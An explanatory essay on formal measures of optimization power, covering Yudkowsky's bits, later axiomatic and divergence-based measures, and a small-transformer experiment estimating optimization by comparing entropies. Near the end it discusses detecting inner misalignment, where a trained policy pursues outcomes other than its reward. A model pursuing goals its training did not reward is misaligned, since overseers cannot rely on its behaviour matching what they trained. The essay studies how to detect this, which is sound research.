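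The observer's own beliefs cause the most trouble. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) applies Yudkowsky's formula to his story of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar neighbourhood. Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

Demski objects that the baseline for this case is rather artificial. If we sample possible journeys from the passenger's actual beliefs, the turns vary but the car always reaches the airport in good time, because the passenger trusts the friend. Arriving is then no surprise, so the friend scores about 0. To get a positive score, we have to imagine the friend turning at random at every junction while the roads and the car stay the same. We must already have located the agent to set aside only the fact that the friend is one.

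*[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises a related doubt about defining optimization as pushing the world into low-probability states. An asteroid collision would not seem improbable to astronomers who had predicted the asteroid's path years in advance. Similarly, a good enough predictor would not have been surprised by the success of Tesla and SpaceX, although many people would call their founder a powerful optimizer. Because the measure gives less credit to whatever the observer understands better, it seems to measure the observer's ignorance.

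Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, has answered the objection that knowing how an agent works makes its results count as less optimized. Yudkowsky meant the number of bits as a direct application of Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. It measures how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present. Reading the tidying robot's code changes what we expect of the room with the robot in it, but not what we expect of the room without it, so the figure is still 11 bits.

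This deals with the well-informed predictor but doesn't answer Demski's objection, because we still have to decide what to remove in the "no optimizer" case. For a learned policy, that decision is usually manageable because the measurer knows which network chooses the actions and can switch it off or replace it with a random policy. The decision is harder when the environment contains other agents, such as a person who would have tidied the room anyway.

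The philosopher Daniel Herrmann describes a more general tension. We think of an optimizer as very likely to hit a narrow target, but if "narrow" means "unlikely to happen", a target that the optimizer is very likely to hit isn't narrow. It is narrow only under some other measure of the outcomes, which depends on how we describe them. The irrelevant switches caused the same problem for Flint's definition, and default probabilities help here too. If we group the seven lesser rooms together as "elsewhere", the best room becomes one of two outcomes, but its default probability is still 1/8, so reaching it is still worth 3 bits.

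### Surprise as evidence for an optimizer

Yudkowsky says that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes. One commenter compared this to a common fallacy about p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. To judge whether there is an optimizer, we should compare the probability of the actual outcome with and without one.

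The commenter imagined that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well by default is only 1 in 1,024. Similarly, if policy A is the only optimizer that might be in the building, finding the agent in the second-best room shows that A isn't running, even though the outcome is worth 2 bits.

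The objection is correct, but it limits how the score can be used more than it undermines the definition. A score in bits measures how improbable the result is under the default. Whether a high score makes an optimizer likely depends on which optimizers might be present and what they would have done.

### Effort, knowledge and luck

The philosopher Toby Ord posed two problems in the thread under Yudkowsky's essay. In the first, a system must output ten million bits with no two consecutive bits different. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. (Yudkowsky calls this "the alternating-bits problem". Strictly alternating bits would also allow two solutions, so the score would be the same.) In the second, the ten million bits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits,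 for example 9,000,000 if there were 2 to the power of a million pleasant files. Yet a few lines of code solve the first problem, while the second seems to need far more work and intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy because we immediately see the short program that solves it and hardly notice the work of inventing that program. It would be the harder of the two for someone who could only try random strings and be told "yes" or "no". Some minds might also struggle to keep ten million bits the same but find it easy to sing MP3s. He concluded that impressiveness to humans is a complicated notion, which we should build out of the simpler notion of optimization.

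This is a reasonable defence of the formula as a measure of results, but it means accepting that the score doesn't measure how difficult the task was. Weighting policies by simplicity brings the scores closer to Ord's intuition. A program that prints ten million 0s is very short, so it can't score much under Kosoy and Appel's measure with a simplicity prior. The program for the song may be much longer, although a simple, repetitive tune might have a short program too.

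Another commenter compared a climber that always walks uphill with one that can find the highest peak in a mountain range. On a landscape with a single hill, they reach equally good points and get equal scores, but in a range the first climber gets stuck on the nearest hill. Yudkowsky again classed this as a question about effort. He said he was adding up probability, not describing the landscape relative to a particular search method. The commenter proposed averaging over a class of landscapes, much as we averaged over the 100 starting states, and that does distinguish the two climbers.

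Others in the thread complained that the score depends too much on the size of the search space. Suppose the task is to find the shortest program that outputs the human genome. Raising the maximum program length from one gigabyte to ten probably makes no difference to a sensible searcher, but if every candidate counts equally, it adds about 72 billion bits to the score for the same solution. One participant suggested weighting candidates by simplicity, which largely removes this problem because the extra programs have almost no weight.

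A person can also score highly because of something they were told. In one commenter's example, someone tells the village idiot the password to an enormous, abandoned online bank account. The idiot can now bring about things that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. If the password is ten random lower-case letters, a random guess has one chance in about 140 trillion of being right, so logging in is worth 47 bits. In a reverse example, a brilliant AI runs on a disconnected computer with sensors but no way to affect the world, so it gets no credit.

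Yudkowsky was asked a similar question, about how optimization power differs from wealth and power, and replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in one arbitrary domain. He defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, and a bank password doesn't help in most of them. We can also change the default by giving the reference agent the password. Logging in is then worth close to 0 bits, and any remaining score depends on what the idiot does with the money. For a learned policy, this means giving the reference agent the same information and tools as the policy.

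The remaining objection is that the formula doesn't count trials or resources. An agent with no skill could look into eight rooms at random, with repeats allowed, and settle in the best one it saw. It would average 2.59 bits, more than B or C. Given unlimited attempts, blind search can reach any score, including A's, and each extra bit doubles the number of attempts it needs.

A later comment in the same thread separates power from effort. Power is the effect that others can observe, regardless of how the search works. Effort depends on the particular searcher and is roughly the number of rounds of search times the cost of each round. The formula is meant to measure only power, but effort is easy to report alongside it. A result worth 30 bits would take blind search about a billion attempts, so a system that achieves it in a thousand is about a million times more efficient than blind search,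 while one that needs the full billion is no more efficient.

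## Checking whether a measure behaves consistently

Averaging bits, as we did for the eight rooms, treats the bits as utilities. Someone who already has a utility function may want a measure that reflects it. In 2023 Matt MacDermott, who later led the goal-directedness work described earlier, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for one. Following the example of Claude Shannon's information theory, which turned a vague idea into a quantity in bits, they listed the properties a sensible measure of optimization should have and checked the existing proposals against the list.

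### The requirements

Their requirements use expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes. Here, p is the default distribution over outcomes, q is the distribution the policy produces, and u is the utility function. EU(q) is the expected utility under q, and M(p, q, u) is the measure's score. In the table, r is the distribution another policy produces.

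| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | M is continuous in p, q and u | Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump |
| Invariance to the unit | M(p, q, αu) = M(p, q, u) for α > 0 | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing |
| Invariance to the zero | M(p, q, u + β) = M(p, q, u) | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing |
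| Zero for no gain | M(p, q, u) = 0 if EU(q) = EU(p) | A policy that leaves expected utility where it was scores 0 |
| Strict monotonicity | M(p, q, u) > M(p, r, u) if EU(q) > EU(r) | Higher expected utility always means a higher score |
| Linearity in mixtures | M(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λM(p, q, u) + (1−λ)M(p, r, u) | Choosing at random between two policies earns the average of their scores |

Linearity is the least obvious of these properties. A measure is linear exactly when we can compute it by scoring each outcome separately and averaging those scores over the outcomes the policy produces. Shannon's theory has this structure, since entropy is the average surprise of individual events.

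The score should be continuous except at a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. No policy can gain anything under such a function, so every score there is 0. Multiplying any other utility function by a small enough positive number brings it as close as we like to a constant one, and this rescaling must not change the score. If the score also had to be continuous at constant functions, it would be 0 for every policy and every utility function.

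A measure of goal-directedness should also meet the two invariance requirements, but meeting them doesn't make scores for different goals comparable. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two agents that are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other has an impossible one. A measure based on results will presumably favour the agent with the easy goal. The commenter concluded that we should compare only agents with the same utility function. Invariance makes those comparisons independent of the units.

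MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if, for example, its scores change drastically when someone adds an impossible outcome to the list. It is interesting if we could learn something from it that we wouldn't easily learn from expected utility.

### A safe outcome and a gamble

Suppose there are three outcomes, equally likely by default, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. One policy always gets the middle outcome. Another gets the worst or the best, each with probability 1/2.

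The safe policy has an expected utility of 3. The default chance of doing at least that well is 2/3, so the policy scores 0.58 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The gamble has an expected utility of 2, but it averages 0.79 bits, because the best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0. The measure therefore fails strict monotonicity.

The default has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. The gamble scores higher even though its expected utility is lower, and the default should have scored 0. The measure is also discontinuous. If we gradually raise the utility of the worst outcome from 0 to 3, the middle outcome stays at 0.58 bits until the two are tied, then drops to 0 because every outcome is now at least as good as it.

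Yudkowsky's measure meets the other three requirements. Changing the unit or zero of utility doesn't change the ranking, and a policy's score is an average over outcomes. The measure fails tests about utilities, which isn't surprising because he designed it for preference orderings. Several people have tried to repair it.

### Three repairs

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* keeps the logarithm but replaces the default probability of doing at least this well with the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least this good. The modified measure measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome's, so the choice of zero doesn't matter.

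In our example, the best outcome contributes 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together contribute all of it, so the middle outcome scores 0. The gamble now averages 0.40 bits and the safe policy scores 0. The middle of three outcomes always scores 0 on this measure, however good it is, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total. This defeats the purpose of using utilities, which was to give more credit for a second-best outcome when it is nearly as good as the best.

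The modified measure also behaves strangely when we add an impossible outcome. If that outcome has a utility of −1,000, the best outcome's score rises from 0.81 to 1.58 bits and the middle one's from 0 to 0.58. These are almost exactly Yudkowsky's figures, because the three real outcomes are nearly equal in utility compared with the impossible one. The post claims that this trick can make the score arbitrarily low. That doesn't follow from the formula, but an impossible outcome still shouldn't affect the score. Measuring utility relative to the default's expected utility doesn't help, because the total is then 0 and the formula divides by it.

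Alex Altair had tried something else in 2012, based on how quickly expected utility changes over time. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant score to mean exponential growth, on the grounds that optimizers naturally improve themselves and get better and better returns. The rate of change alone fails the second test, because a constant rate gives only straight-line growth. Dividing the rate by the current expected utility passes it, but gives the wrong sign when expected utility is negative. Altair tentatively divided by the absolute value instead. To compare a policy with a default, the formula becomes

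(EU(q) − EU(p)) / |EU(p)|

The score depends on where zero is on the utility scale. A rise from 2 to 3 scores 0.5, but if we add 100 to every utility, the same rise scores about 0.01. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, since an optimizer without any resources can't do anything. A commenter replied that this confuses how good the world is now with the resources for improving it later. I find the reply convincing, because someone who wants a forest left alone may be perfectly satisfied with it and have no means of protecting it. The same commenter doubted the exponential test, arguing that exponential growth in utility should require growing optimization power.

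The third proposal translates utility into description length. An efficient code describes an outcome of probability p in −log₂ p bits, so likely outcomes get short descriptions. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) shows that any utility function corresponds to such a code. It assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. For example, utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give weights of 1, 8 and 16, so the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average description length.

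This ranks the two policies correctly, with 1.64 bits for the safe policy and an average of 2.64 for the gamble. But the 1-bit difference is just the difference between their expected utilities, 2 and 3. Doubling all the utilities makes it 2 bits without changing anyone's preferences. Wentworth pointed out that the scale is a free choice, and he was interested in the translation mainly as a possible foundation for a theory of agents. Real systems tend to choose better options more often without always choosing the best one, so a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that how sharply a system favours better options might set the scale. Nobody in the thread explained how to find that scale for a given system.

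### What is left if all six hold

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a measure can meet all six requirements only by restating expected utility. It has to take the form

M(p, q, u) = s × (EU(q) − EU(p))

where s is a positive scaling factor that can depend on the default and the utility function but not on what the policy does.

The three outcomes show why. By linearity, each has its own score, and a policy's score is the average of these scores, weighted by probability. A policy that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3, and so does one that gets the best outcome with probability 3/4 and the worst with probability 1/4. These two policies must have equal scores. If one scored lower, we could improve it very slightly. It would then have the higher expected utility but still the lower score, which would violate monotonicity. The middle outcome's score is therefore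 3/4 of the way from the worst outcome's score to the best's, just as its utility is.

The same argument works for any number of outcomes, so the scores are the utilities with a new unit and zero. This is part of a standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in unit and zero. A policy that gains nothing over the default has to score 0, so the zero is the default's expected utility. Only the unit, s, is left to choose, and it has to shrink when the utilities are scaled up.

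This still leaves many possible measures, because s can be chosen in many ways. One commenter suggested measuring a policy's improvement over the default in standard deviations of utility under the default. Here the standard deviation is 1.70, so the safe policy scores 0.39 and the gamble −0.20. The commenter also suggested a scale on which the best possible result scores 1, which gives 0.4 and −0.2. The commenter meant the first scale for weak optimizers and the second for strong ones that get close to the maximum. Both meet the six requirements, provided that utility varies under the default.

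MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept that some subtler choice of s might be interesting, but they take their result as moderately strong evidence against it. The standard-deviation version seems unlikely to lead to a new theory, but it is still a sensible way to report results because it compares a policy's gain with ordinary chance variation and ignores impossible outcomes.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

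To get something other than rescaled expected utility, we have to drop a requirement. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested a measure that drops linearity. It starts from disturbance, which is how far a policy moves the world from its default, for better or worse. The amount of optimization is then the least disturbance that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the policy's. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score is

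the minimum of D(p ‖ r) over all distributions r with EU(r) ≥ EU(q)

where D(p ‖ r) is the divergence of the default p from r.

Because the measure takes the minimum, a policy gets no credit for disturbing the default more than its expected utility requires. The safe policy puts all the probability on the middle outcome, which is an infinite disturbance because it rules out outcomes that the default allows. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the worst, middle and best outcomes give the same expected utility of 3 and are only 0.14 bits away from the default, so the safe policy scores 0.14 bits.

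If the only outcomes are success and failure, only one distribution has a given success rate, so the score is the KL divergence. The table uses a default success rate of 50% and also shows the divergence in the other direction, D(r ‖ p).

| Success rate | D(p ‖ r), as proposed | D(r ‖ p), the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.07 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 80% | 0.32 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 99% | 2.33 bits | 0.92 bits |
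| 100% | infinite | 1 bit |

The infinite score is a practical problem because policies that never fail are common in small environments. A policy that always succeeds at an easy task would get the same score as one that always succeeds at a very hard task, as long as the default sometimes fails at both. The reverse direction gives a perfect policy 1 bit here, which matches Yudkowsky's measure, but it gives any success an infinite score when success is impossible by default. In that case, the proposed direction gives only 1 bit for raising the success rate from 0 to 50%.

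A separate rule gives policies that make things worse a score of minus the least disturbance needed to bring expected utility back to the default's level. A fall from 50% to 20% success scores −0.28 bits. The gamble from the earlier example scores −0.02, so it correctly ranks below the safe policy. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel intended this rule for collateral damage. For a policy that deliberately works against the utility function, they suggest measuring how much disturbance it takes to do that badly starting from the default, which gives the fall to 20% a score of −0.32.

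Without linearity, individual outcomes no longer have scores. Suppose a learned policy succeeds 80% of the time from half of its starting states and 50% of the time from the rest, while the default is 50% everywhere. Those success rates score 0.32 and 0 bits, so if we score each starting state separately and average, the policy gets 0.16 bits. If we pool the runs first, the success rate is 65%, halfway between the two, but the policy gets only 0.07 bits. Anyone who reports such a figure has to say which method they used.

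None of the six requirements covers a series of tasks. Shannon required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought a similar rule for optimization was the most interesting direction to pursue. Garrabrant's measure wouldn't satisfy a simple version of this rule. Suppose a policy raises the success rate on each of two independent tasks from 50% to 80%, and utility is the number of successes. Each task scores 0.32 bits separately, but the two score only 0.58 bits together, because a distribution in which the successes tend to coincide reaches the same average with less disturbance.

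### Orderings or utilities

Altair now thinks optimization has nothing to do with utility functions. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that optimization only means that a state moves up an ordering, and that agents need utilities because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose the states rank A, B, C, D, E from worst to best. An agent in C can choose an action with a 30% chance of leading to B and a 70% chance of leading to D, or one with a 40% chance of leading to A and a 60% chance of leading to E. The ordering doesn't determine which action is better. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, doesn't involve this kind of choice, because it moves in whichever direction lowers the error.

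MacDermott wasn't sure that utilities belong only to agents. If a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, we could describe this with something like a utility function. He admitted that it would be circular to derive the function from the ball's behaviour and then use it to measure how well the ball optimizes.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. Altair said he had been working entirely with deterministic systems, where there is a single trajectory and probabilities don't arise. An ordering is enough to compare where two such trajectories end. But a learned policy usually has to handle many starting states, and often chance as well, so testing it produces a distribution of outcomes. Reducing that distribution to one number requires weighting the outcomes, and the weights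 can't be derived from the ordering alone.

### Desirable or difficult

A commenter also objected to monotonicity itself, using the example of someone who wants to maximize expected income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, a strictly monotonic measure gives the job a higher score. The commenter saw no reason to assume that the robbery takes less optimization power, and thought the measure should perhaps reflect how difficult a result is to achieve.

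Another participant called this reasonable but replied that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization, and that someone who achieves a very desirable result probably had many options to choose from. Garrabrant's measure gives priority to desirability here, because the robbery counts only for the smallest disturbance that would have brought in as much money, however much it actually disturbs the world.

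Yudkowsky's bits are closer to a measure of difficulty, at least for random search, but this has its own drawback. *How to measure optimisation power*, an older forum post, points out that an AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's and only slightly better, in which case the AI would be nothing to fear. One reply was that such a gap reveals something about the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the maximum value, no optimizer can gain much from another 100 bits of optimization.

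Even so, bits match difficulty only roughly. In the comments on his post, johnswentworth and a critic discussed a wall with 100 cubby-holes, in ten rows of ten, and ten heavy rocks to put in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Each wants one arrangement out of the same number of possibilities, so both results measure the same number of bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. johnswentworth replied that energy used to lift the rocks is no longer available for other purposes, so a full calculation would include the rest of the world. The critic doubted that this would make bits match difficulty, because using the energy in a charged battery turns it into waste heat, which has many more possible states than the battery had.

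## Estimating optimization in a trained network by comparing entropies

A trained network does not come with a utility function, and the person measuring it may not know which outcomes it favours. We can instead measure how much more predictable events become because the policy fits its response to the situation. This measure is a difference between two entropies and requires no ranking of outcomes. Bostock's *Independent AI Research* (2021), a collection of posts, includes an experiment from March and April 2024 that applied this method to small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

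### Forcing a response meant for another situation

Suppose the agent on the nine-square board is equally likely to start on any square. Policy A (right if possible, otherwise up) always takes it to the top right square, so the entropy of the final square is 0. We can test how much this result depends on responding to the starting square by recording the moves policy A makes from one square and having the agent repeat them from all nine.

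From the centre, policy A moves right and then up. Those two moves take the agent to the goal from four of the nine squares, to the square just below the goal from two, to the square just left of it from two, and to the centre from one, a distribution with an entropy of 1.84 bits. From the goal square, policy A makes no moves. Making no moves from every square leaves the agent wherever it started, so the entropy is 3.17 bits. The moves for the bottom left (right, right, up, up) lead to the goal from every square, because the walls stop the agent from overshooting, so the entropy is 0. Averaged over all nine lists of moves, the entropy is 1.67 bits. The entropy was 0 when each square had its own list, so the difference, policy A's optimization score, is 1.67 bits.

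The general procedure has four steps.

1. Take a sample of histories, let the policy respond to each one, and record what follows. Calculate the entropy of these outcomes.
2. Take the policy's response to one history and force it on every history in the sample. Record what follows and calculate the entropy again.
3. Repeat step 2 with each of the other responses, and average the entropies.
4. Subtract the entropy in step 1 from this average.

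Bostock calls this the split-history method because it splits the past into two independent copies, one that determines the response and one that determines everything else.

An earlier post by Bostock, *Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions*, explains why step 3 averages the entropies instead of pooling all the outcomes and calculating one entropy. Suppose an agent pushes a number 80% of the way toward zero, so that 10 becomes 2. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, their spread shrinks to a fifth and the entropy falls by ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If we instead push each number by an amount chosen for a different number and pool the results, the entropy is 1.86 nats higher than when the agent responds to each number. This difference is too high because it counts the variation in the numbers twice, once directly and once through the pushes. Holding each push fixed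 while the numbers vary, then averaging the entropies, gives a difference of 1.61 nats. The post leaves open whether the extension to probability distributions is fully valid.

An agent scores above 0 only if it fits its responses to the situation. An agent that always moves right, right, up, up reaches the goal from every square, as policy A does, but scores 0 because forcing its response on other squares changes nothing. If an agent ignores the situation and picks its moves at random, it can score below 0 because its randomness adds to the entropy in step 1.

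### How much information the policy needs

Touchette and Lloyd (2004) had already made nearly the same comparison in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They distinguish closed-loop control, which responds to the system's state, from open-loop control, which doesn't. They calculate the entropy that remains when a controller applies one fixed action to every state, which is the quantity in step 2.

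One of their examples is a controller that can either flip a bit or leave it alone. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, no fixed action makes it more predictable. A controller that sees the bit can make it 0 every time, and so removes 1 bit of entropy by using 1 bit of information. Their earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, gives the general rule:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

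Here ΔH(closed) is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes, ΔH(open) is the most that any open-loop controller could remove, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the initial state and the controller's action. A controller with n bits of information about the state can therefore remove at most n more bits of entropy than the best fixed response.

A policy's score by the split-history method can exceed the number of bits of information it used. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of 16 places, 8 on the left and 8 on the right. One button moves the object into a box if it is on the left, and another does so if it is on the right. A policy that sees which side the object is on always gets it into the box, so the final entropy is 0. If we instead force the same button in every case, the object ends in the box half the time and in one of 8 other places the rest of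 the time, for an entropy of 2.5 bits. The policy therefore scores 2.5 bits but has used only 1 bit of information.

The rule still holds, because Touchette and Lloyd compare the controller with the best a fixed response could do from any distribution of starting states. When the object is certain to be on one button's side, that button removes 3 bits, and adding 1 bit of information accounts for the 4 bits that the policy removes. Bostock compares the policy only with its own responses, from the actual distribution. A positive score still shows that the policy uses some information about the situation, since a policy whose responses are unrelated to the situation can't score above 0.

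### The transformer experiment

Bostock needed a task in which the right response depends on the history, and used a sequence of whole numbers that looks random but is 98% predictable. The rule for the next number adds 1 to each of the previous 16 numbers, multiplies the results, takes the remainder after division by 17, and then takes the remainder of that after division by 8. In 2% of cases, a random number from 0 to 7 replaces the result. The rule also adds 8 to every second number, so the sequence alternates between 0–7 and 8–15.

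The transformers first learned to predict the next number from the previous 20. In the reinforcement learning phase, the model supplied every second number (those from 8 to 15), and the rule supplied the one after it. The reward depended on the rule's number, so the model had to choose its outputs for their effect on the next step.

For example, suppose the reward is for a 0 or a 4, and the 15 numbers before the model's output give a product with remainder 1. If the model outputs 11, the rule multiplies by 12 and gets a remainder of 12, which leaves 4 after division by 8, so the model succeeds. If the earlier numbers give a remainder of 3 instead, the same output leads to 36, whose remainder is 2, so the model fails. It could have succeeded with an output of 10, which leads to 0. For a few histories, the model can succeed only through the 2% randomness. If the earlier remainder is 2, for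 instance, all eight outputs otherwise lead to odd numbers.

The three reward conditions rewarded 2 of the 8 possible outcomes (0 and 4), 4 of them (0, 2, 4 and 6), and 6 of them (all except 3 and 7). In each condition, Bostock trained five models at each of four sizes, from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters (adjustable weights). Training reinforced successful choices but did not penalize failures, because even slight penalties made the models worse at everything. A little continued training on prediction kept the models from forgetting the sequence.

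To measure optimization, Bostock applied the split-history procedure to 200 sequences, repeated this 10 times, and averaged the results. A sample this small tends to make entropy estimates too low, by about 0.02 nats with eight outcomes, but much of this error cancels when one entropy is subtracted from the other.

Success rates were well above chance in all three conditions, and both success rates and measured optimization rose with model size. As a check, Bostock also measured the number-generating rule by letting it choose the numbers in place of the models. The rule scored above zero because the sequence isn't fully random, and every model scored at least as high. However, the range of model sizes is narrow, and the largest models showed signs of overfitting in the prediction phase, meaning they had partly memorized their training data.

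### Predicting the score from the success rate

We can work out what a model should score if it pursues its reward and nothing else. Let n be the number of outcomes, p the share of them that earn a reward, and s the model's success rate. Suppose the model has no preference among the rewarded outcomes or among the others. Each rewarded outcome then has probability s/(np), and each of the others has probability (1−s)/(n(1−p)). The entropy when the model responds normally is

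−s ln(s/(np)) − (1−s) ln((1−s)/(n(1−p)))

If a forced response makes all n outcomes equally likely, the entropy is ln n. Subtracting the first entropy from the second cancels n, and the predicted optimization is

s ln(s/p) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/(1−p))

This is the KL divergence of the model's success rate from the chance rate. For the mouse and its cheese, it is 0.19 nats, the same as the mouse's score on MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy measure.

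The table gives the predictions for two success rates in the three reward conditions.

| Rewarded outcomes | Chance rate | Prediction at 85% success | Prediction at 100% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 0.80 nats | 1.39 nats |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.27 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 0.03 nats | 0.29 nats |

Most models scored close to the prediction for their own reward. This suggests that the two assumptions were roughly right, and that most models didn't strongly favour particular outcomes within the rewarded set. It isn't strong evidence that the method detects anything new, because the formula follows from the success rate by arithmetic once the assumptions hold.

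Some models scored below the prediction, which should be impossible if forced responses make all outcomes equally likely. Bostock attributes this partly to measurement error and partly to that assumption, which is unlikely to hold exactly. If the forced entropy is 2.00 nats instead of ln 8 (about 2.08), every score falls by 0.08 nats. This drop is larger than the predicted score for a model with 85% success in the third condition, so small differences in that condition mean little.

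### Scores that the success rate cannot explain

A model's measured optimization can also be far above the prediction. Bostock imagines a model in the third condition that produces a 2 in 85% of cases and a 3 in the other 15%. The actual sequence doesn't allow this, but the arithmetic is the same. A 2 earns a reward and a 3 doesn't, so the success rate is 85% and the predicted optimization is 0.03 nats. But the entropy of the outcomes is only 0.42 nats, so the measured optimization is 2.08 − 0.42 = 1.66 nats.

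The excess of 1.63 nats, which is almost all of the model's steering, comes from choices that don't affect the reward. When the model succeeds, it always produces the same one of six successful outcomes, which contributes 0.85 × ln 6, or 1.52 nats. When it fails, it always produces the same one of two failing outcomes, which contributes 0.15 × ln 2, or 0.10 nats. The unrounded terms add up to 1.63 nats.

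The same reasoning can identify a model trained on a different reward. Suppose a model trained on the first condition produces 0 in 40% of cases, 4 in another 40%, and the other six outcomes equally often in the remaining 20%. It scores 0.67 nats. Someone who didn't know how the model was trained could compare that score with the score predicted for each possible reward.

| Candidate reward | Success rate | Predicted | Measured |
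|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 80% | 0.67 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 87% | 0.30 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 93% | 0.12 nats | 0.67 nats |

The model's success rate is lowest on the reward it was trained for, because the broader rewards also count some of its mistakes as successes. The training reward can be identified by how well predicted and measured optimization match, but not by choosing the reward with the highest success rate.

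Bostock found this pattern when testing the trained models on each other's tasks. Models trained on two rewarded outcomes typically did well on the task with four, and sometimes beat models of similar size that had trained on it. But their measured optimization was higher than the value predicted for the four-outcome reward. Comparing predicted and measured values distinguished models trained on a given reward from the others, even when one reward's outcomes were a subset of another's.

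Bostock calls such an excess a sign of one type of inner misalignment, a mismatch between what a policy pursues and what its training rewarded. The mismatch can arise because the policy pursues only some rewarded outcomes, avoids only some unrewarded ones, or avoids some rewarded outcomes while pursuing some unrewarded ones.

I think the first of these is weak evidence of a mismatch. A model in the third condition that always produced a 0 would score 2.08 nats, far above the predicted 0.29, yet it would earn every reward. Nothing in the training required it to spread its successes over all six outcomes. The excess does show that the model's behaviour is more specific than the reward requires. Whether this matters depends on what happens when the favoured outcome is no longer available or no longer earns a reward.

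Identifying the goal also requires the right candidate to be on the list. If every candidate leaves an excess, none of them fully accounts for the model's behaviour, but the size of the excess doesn't indicate what is missing.

### Impact and its lower bound

The difference in entropy misses some large effects. Suppose a forced response leads to a 2 in 90% of cases and a 3 in 10%, while the policy's own responses lead to a 2 in 10% and a 3 in 90%. The entropy is the same in both cases, so the policy scores 0 even though it has changed the most likely outcome. A policy that makes outcomes less predictable scores below 0, although it may have changed them just as much.

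Bostock therefore adds a second measure, impact, which is the KL divergence of the outcome distribution under the policy's own responses from the distribution under forced responses. The policy that reverses the 90% and the 10% has an impact of 1.76 nats. Impact is never negative, and it equals the optimization score when forced responses make all outcomes equally likely.

If a policy succeeds at rate s, and forced responses succeed at rate s′, its impact must be at least

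s ln(s/s′) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/(1−s′))

A policy achieves this minimum by raising the probability of every successful outcome by the same factor, s/s′, and lowering the probability of every unsuccessful outcome by a second common factor. Any other change that gives the same success rate has a greater impact, and the excess is change the task didn't require. The minimum-impact change is Garrabrant's least disturbance for a success-or-failure task, with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction.

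Larger models had more impact in the experiment, and their impact tended to be proportionally closer to the minimum. But the minimum was lower than expected because forced responses succeeded surprisingly often. For example, when 2 of the 8 outcomes earn a reward, a model that succeeds 85% of the time has a minimum impact of 0.80 nats if forced responses succeed at the chance rate of 25%, but only 0.15 nats if they succeed 60% of the time.

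The success rate of forced responses hardly changed with model size. Bostock took this to mean that models of all sizes had learned roughly the same bias toward outputs that tend to lead to rewarded numbers whatever came before. For example, a 13 is followed by a 2 more often than a 15 is. Another possible explanation is that the sequence produces some numbers more often by default. If the models learned this bias in training, the split-history method counts something useful they learned as part of the default. Comparing each model with a random output or an untrained network would include the learned bias in the measurement, but would no longer isolate the responses fitted to the situation.

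Impact was also worse than optimization at identifying which reward a model had trained on. Models tested on the wrong task tended to move away from the minimum faster as the minimum rose, but the groups overlapped more. The comparison excludes the models trained on six rewarded outcomes because they did so badly on the task that Bostock couldn't calculate a minimum for them.

### Letting models estimate their own optimization

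The procedure requires a way to find out what would follow a forced response. The experiment could use the rule that generates the sequence, but nobody has such a rule for most real environments. Bostock therefore tried replacing the rule with each model's own predictions of the next number, and had kept training the models on prediction for this purpose.

Estimates of optimization from models trained on six rewarded outcomes were close to the measured values. With four rewarded outcomes the estimates were too low, and with two they were even further below the measured values. The estimates of impact were even less accurate.

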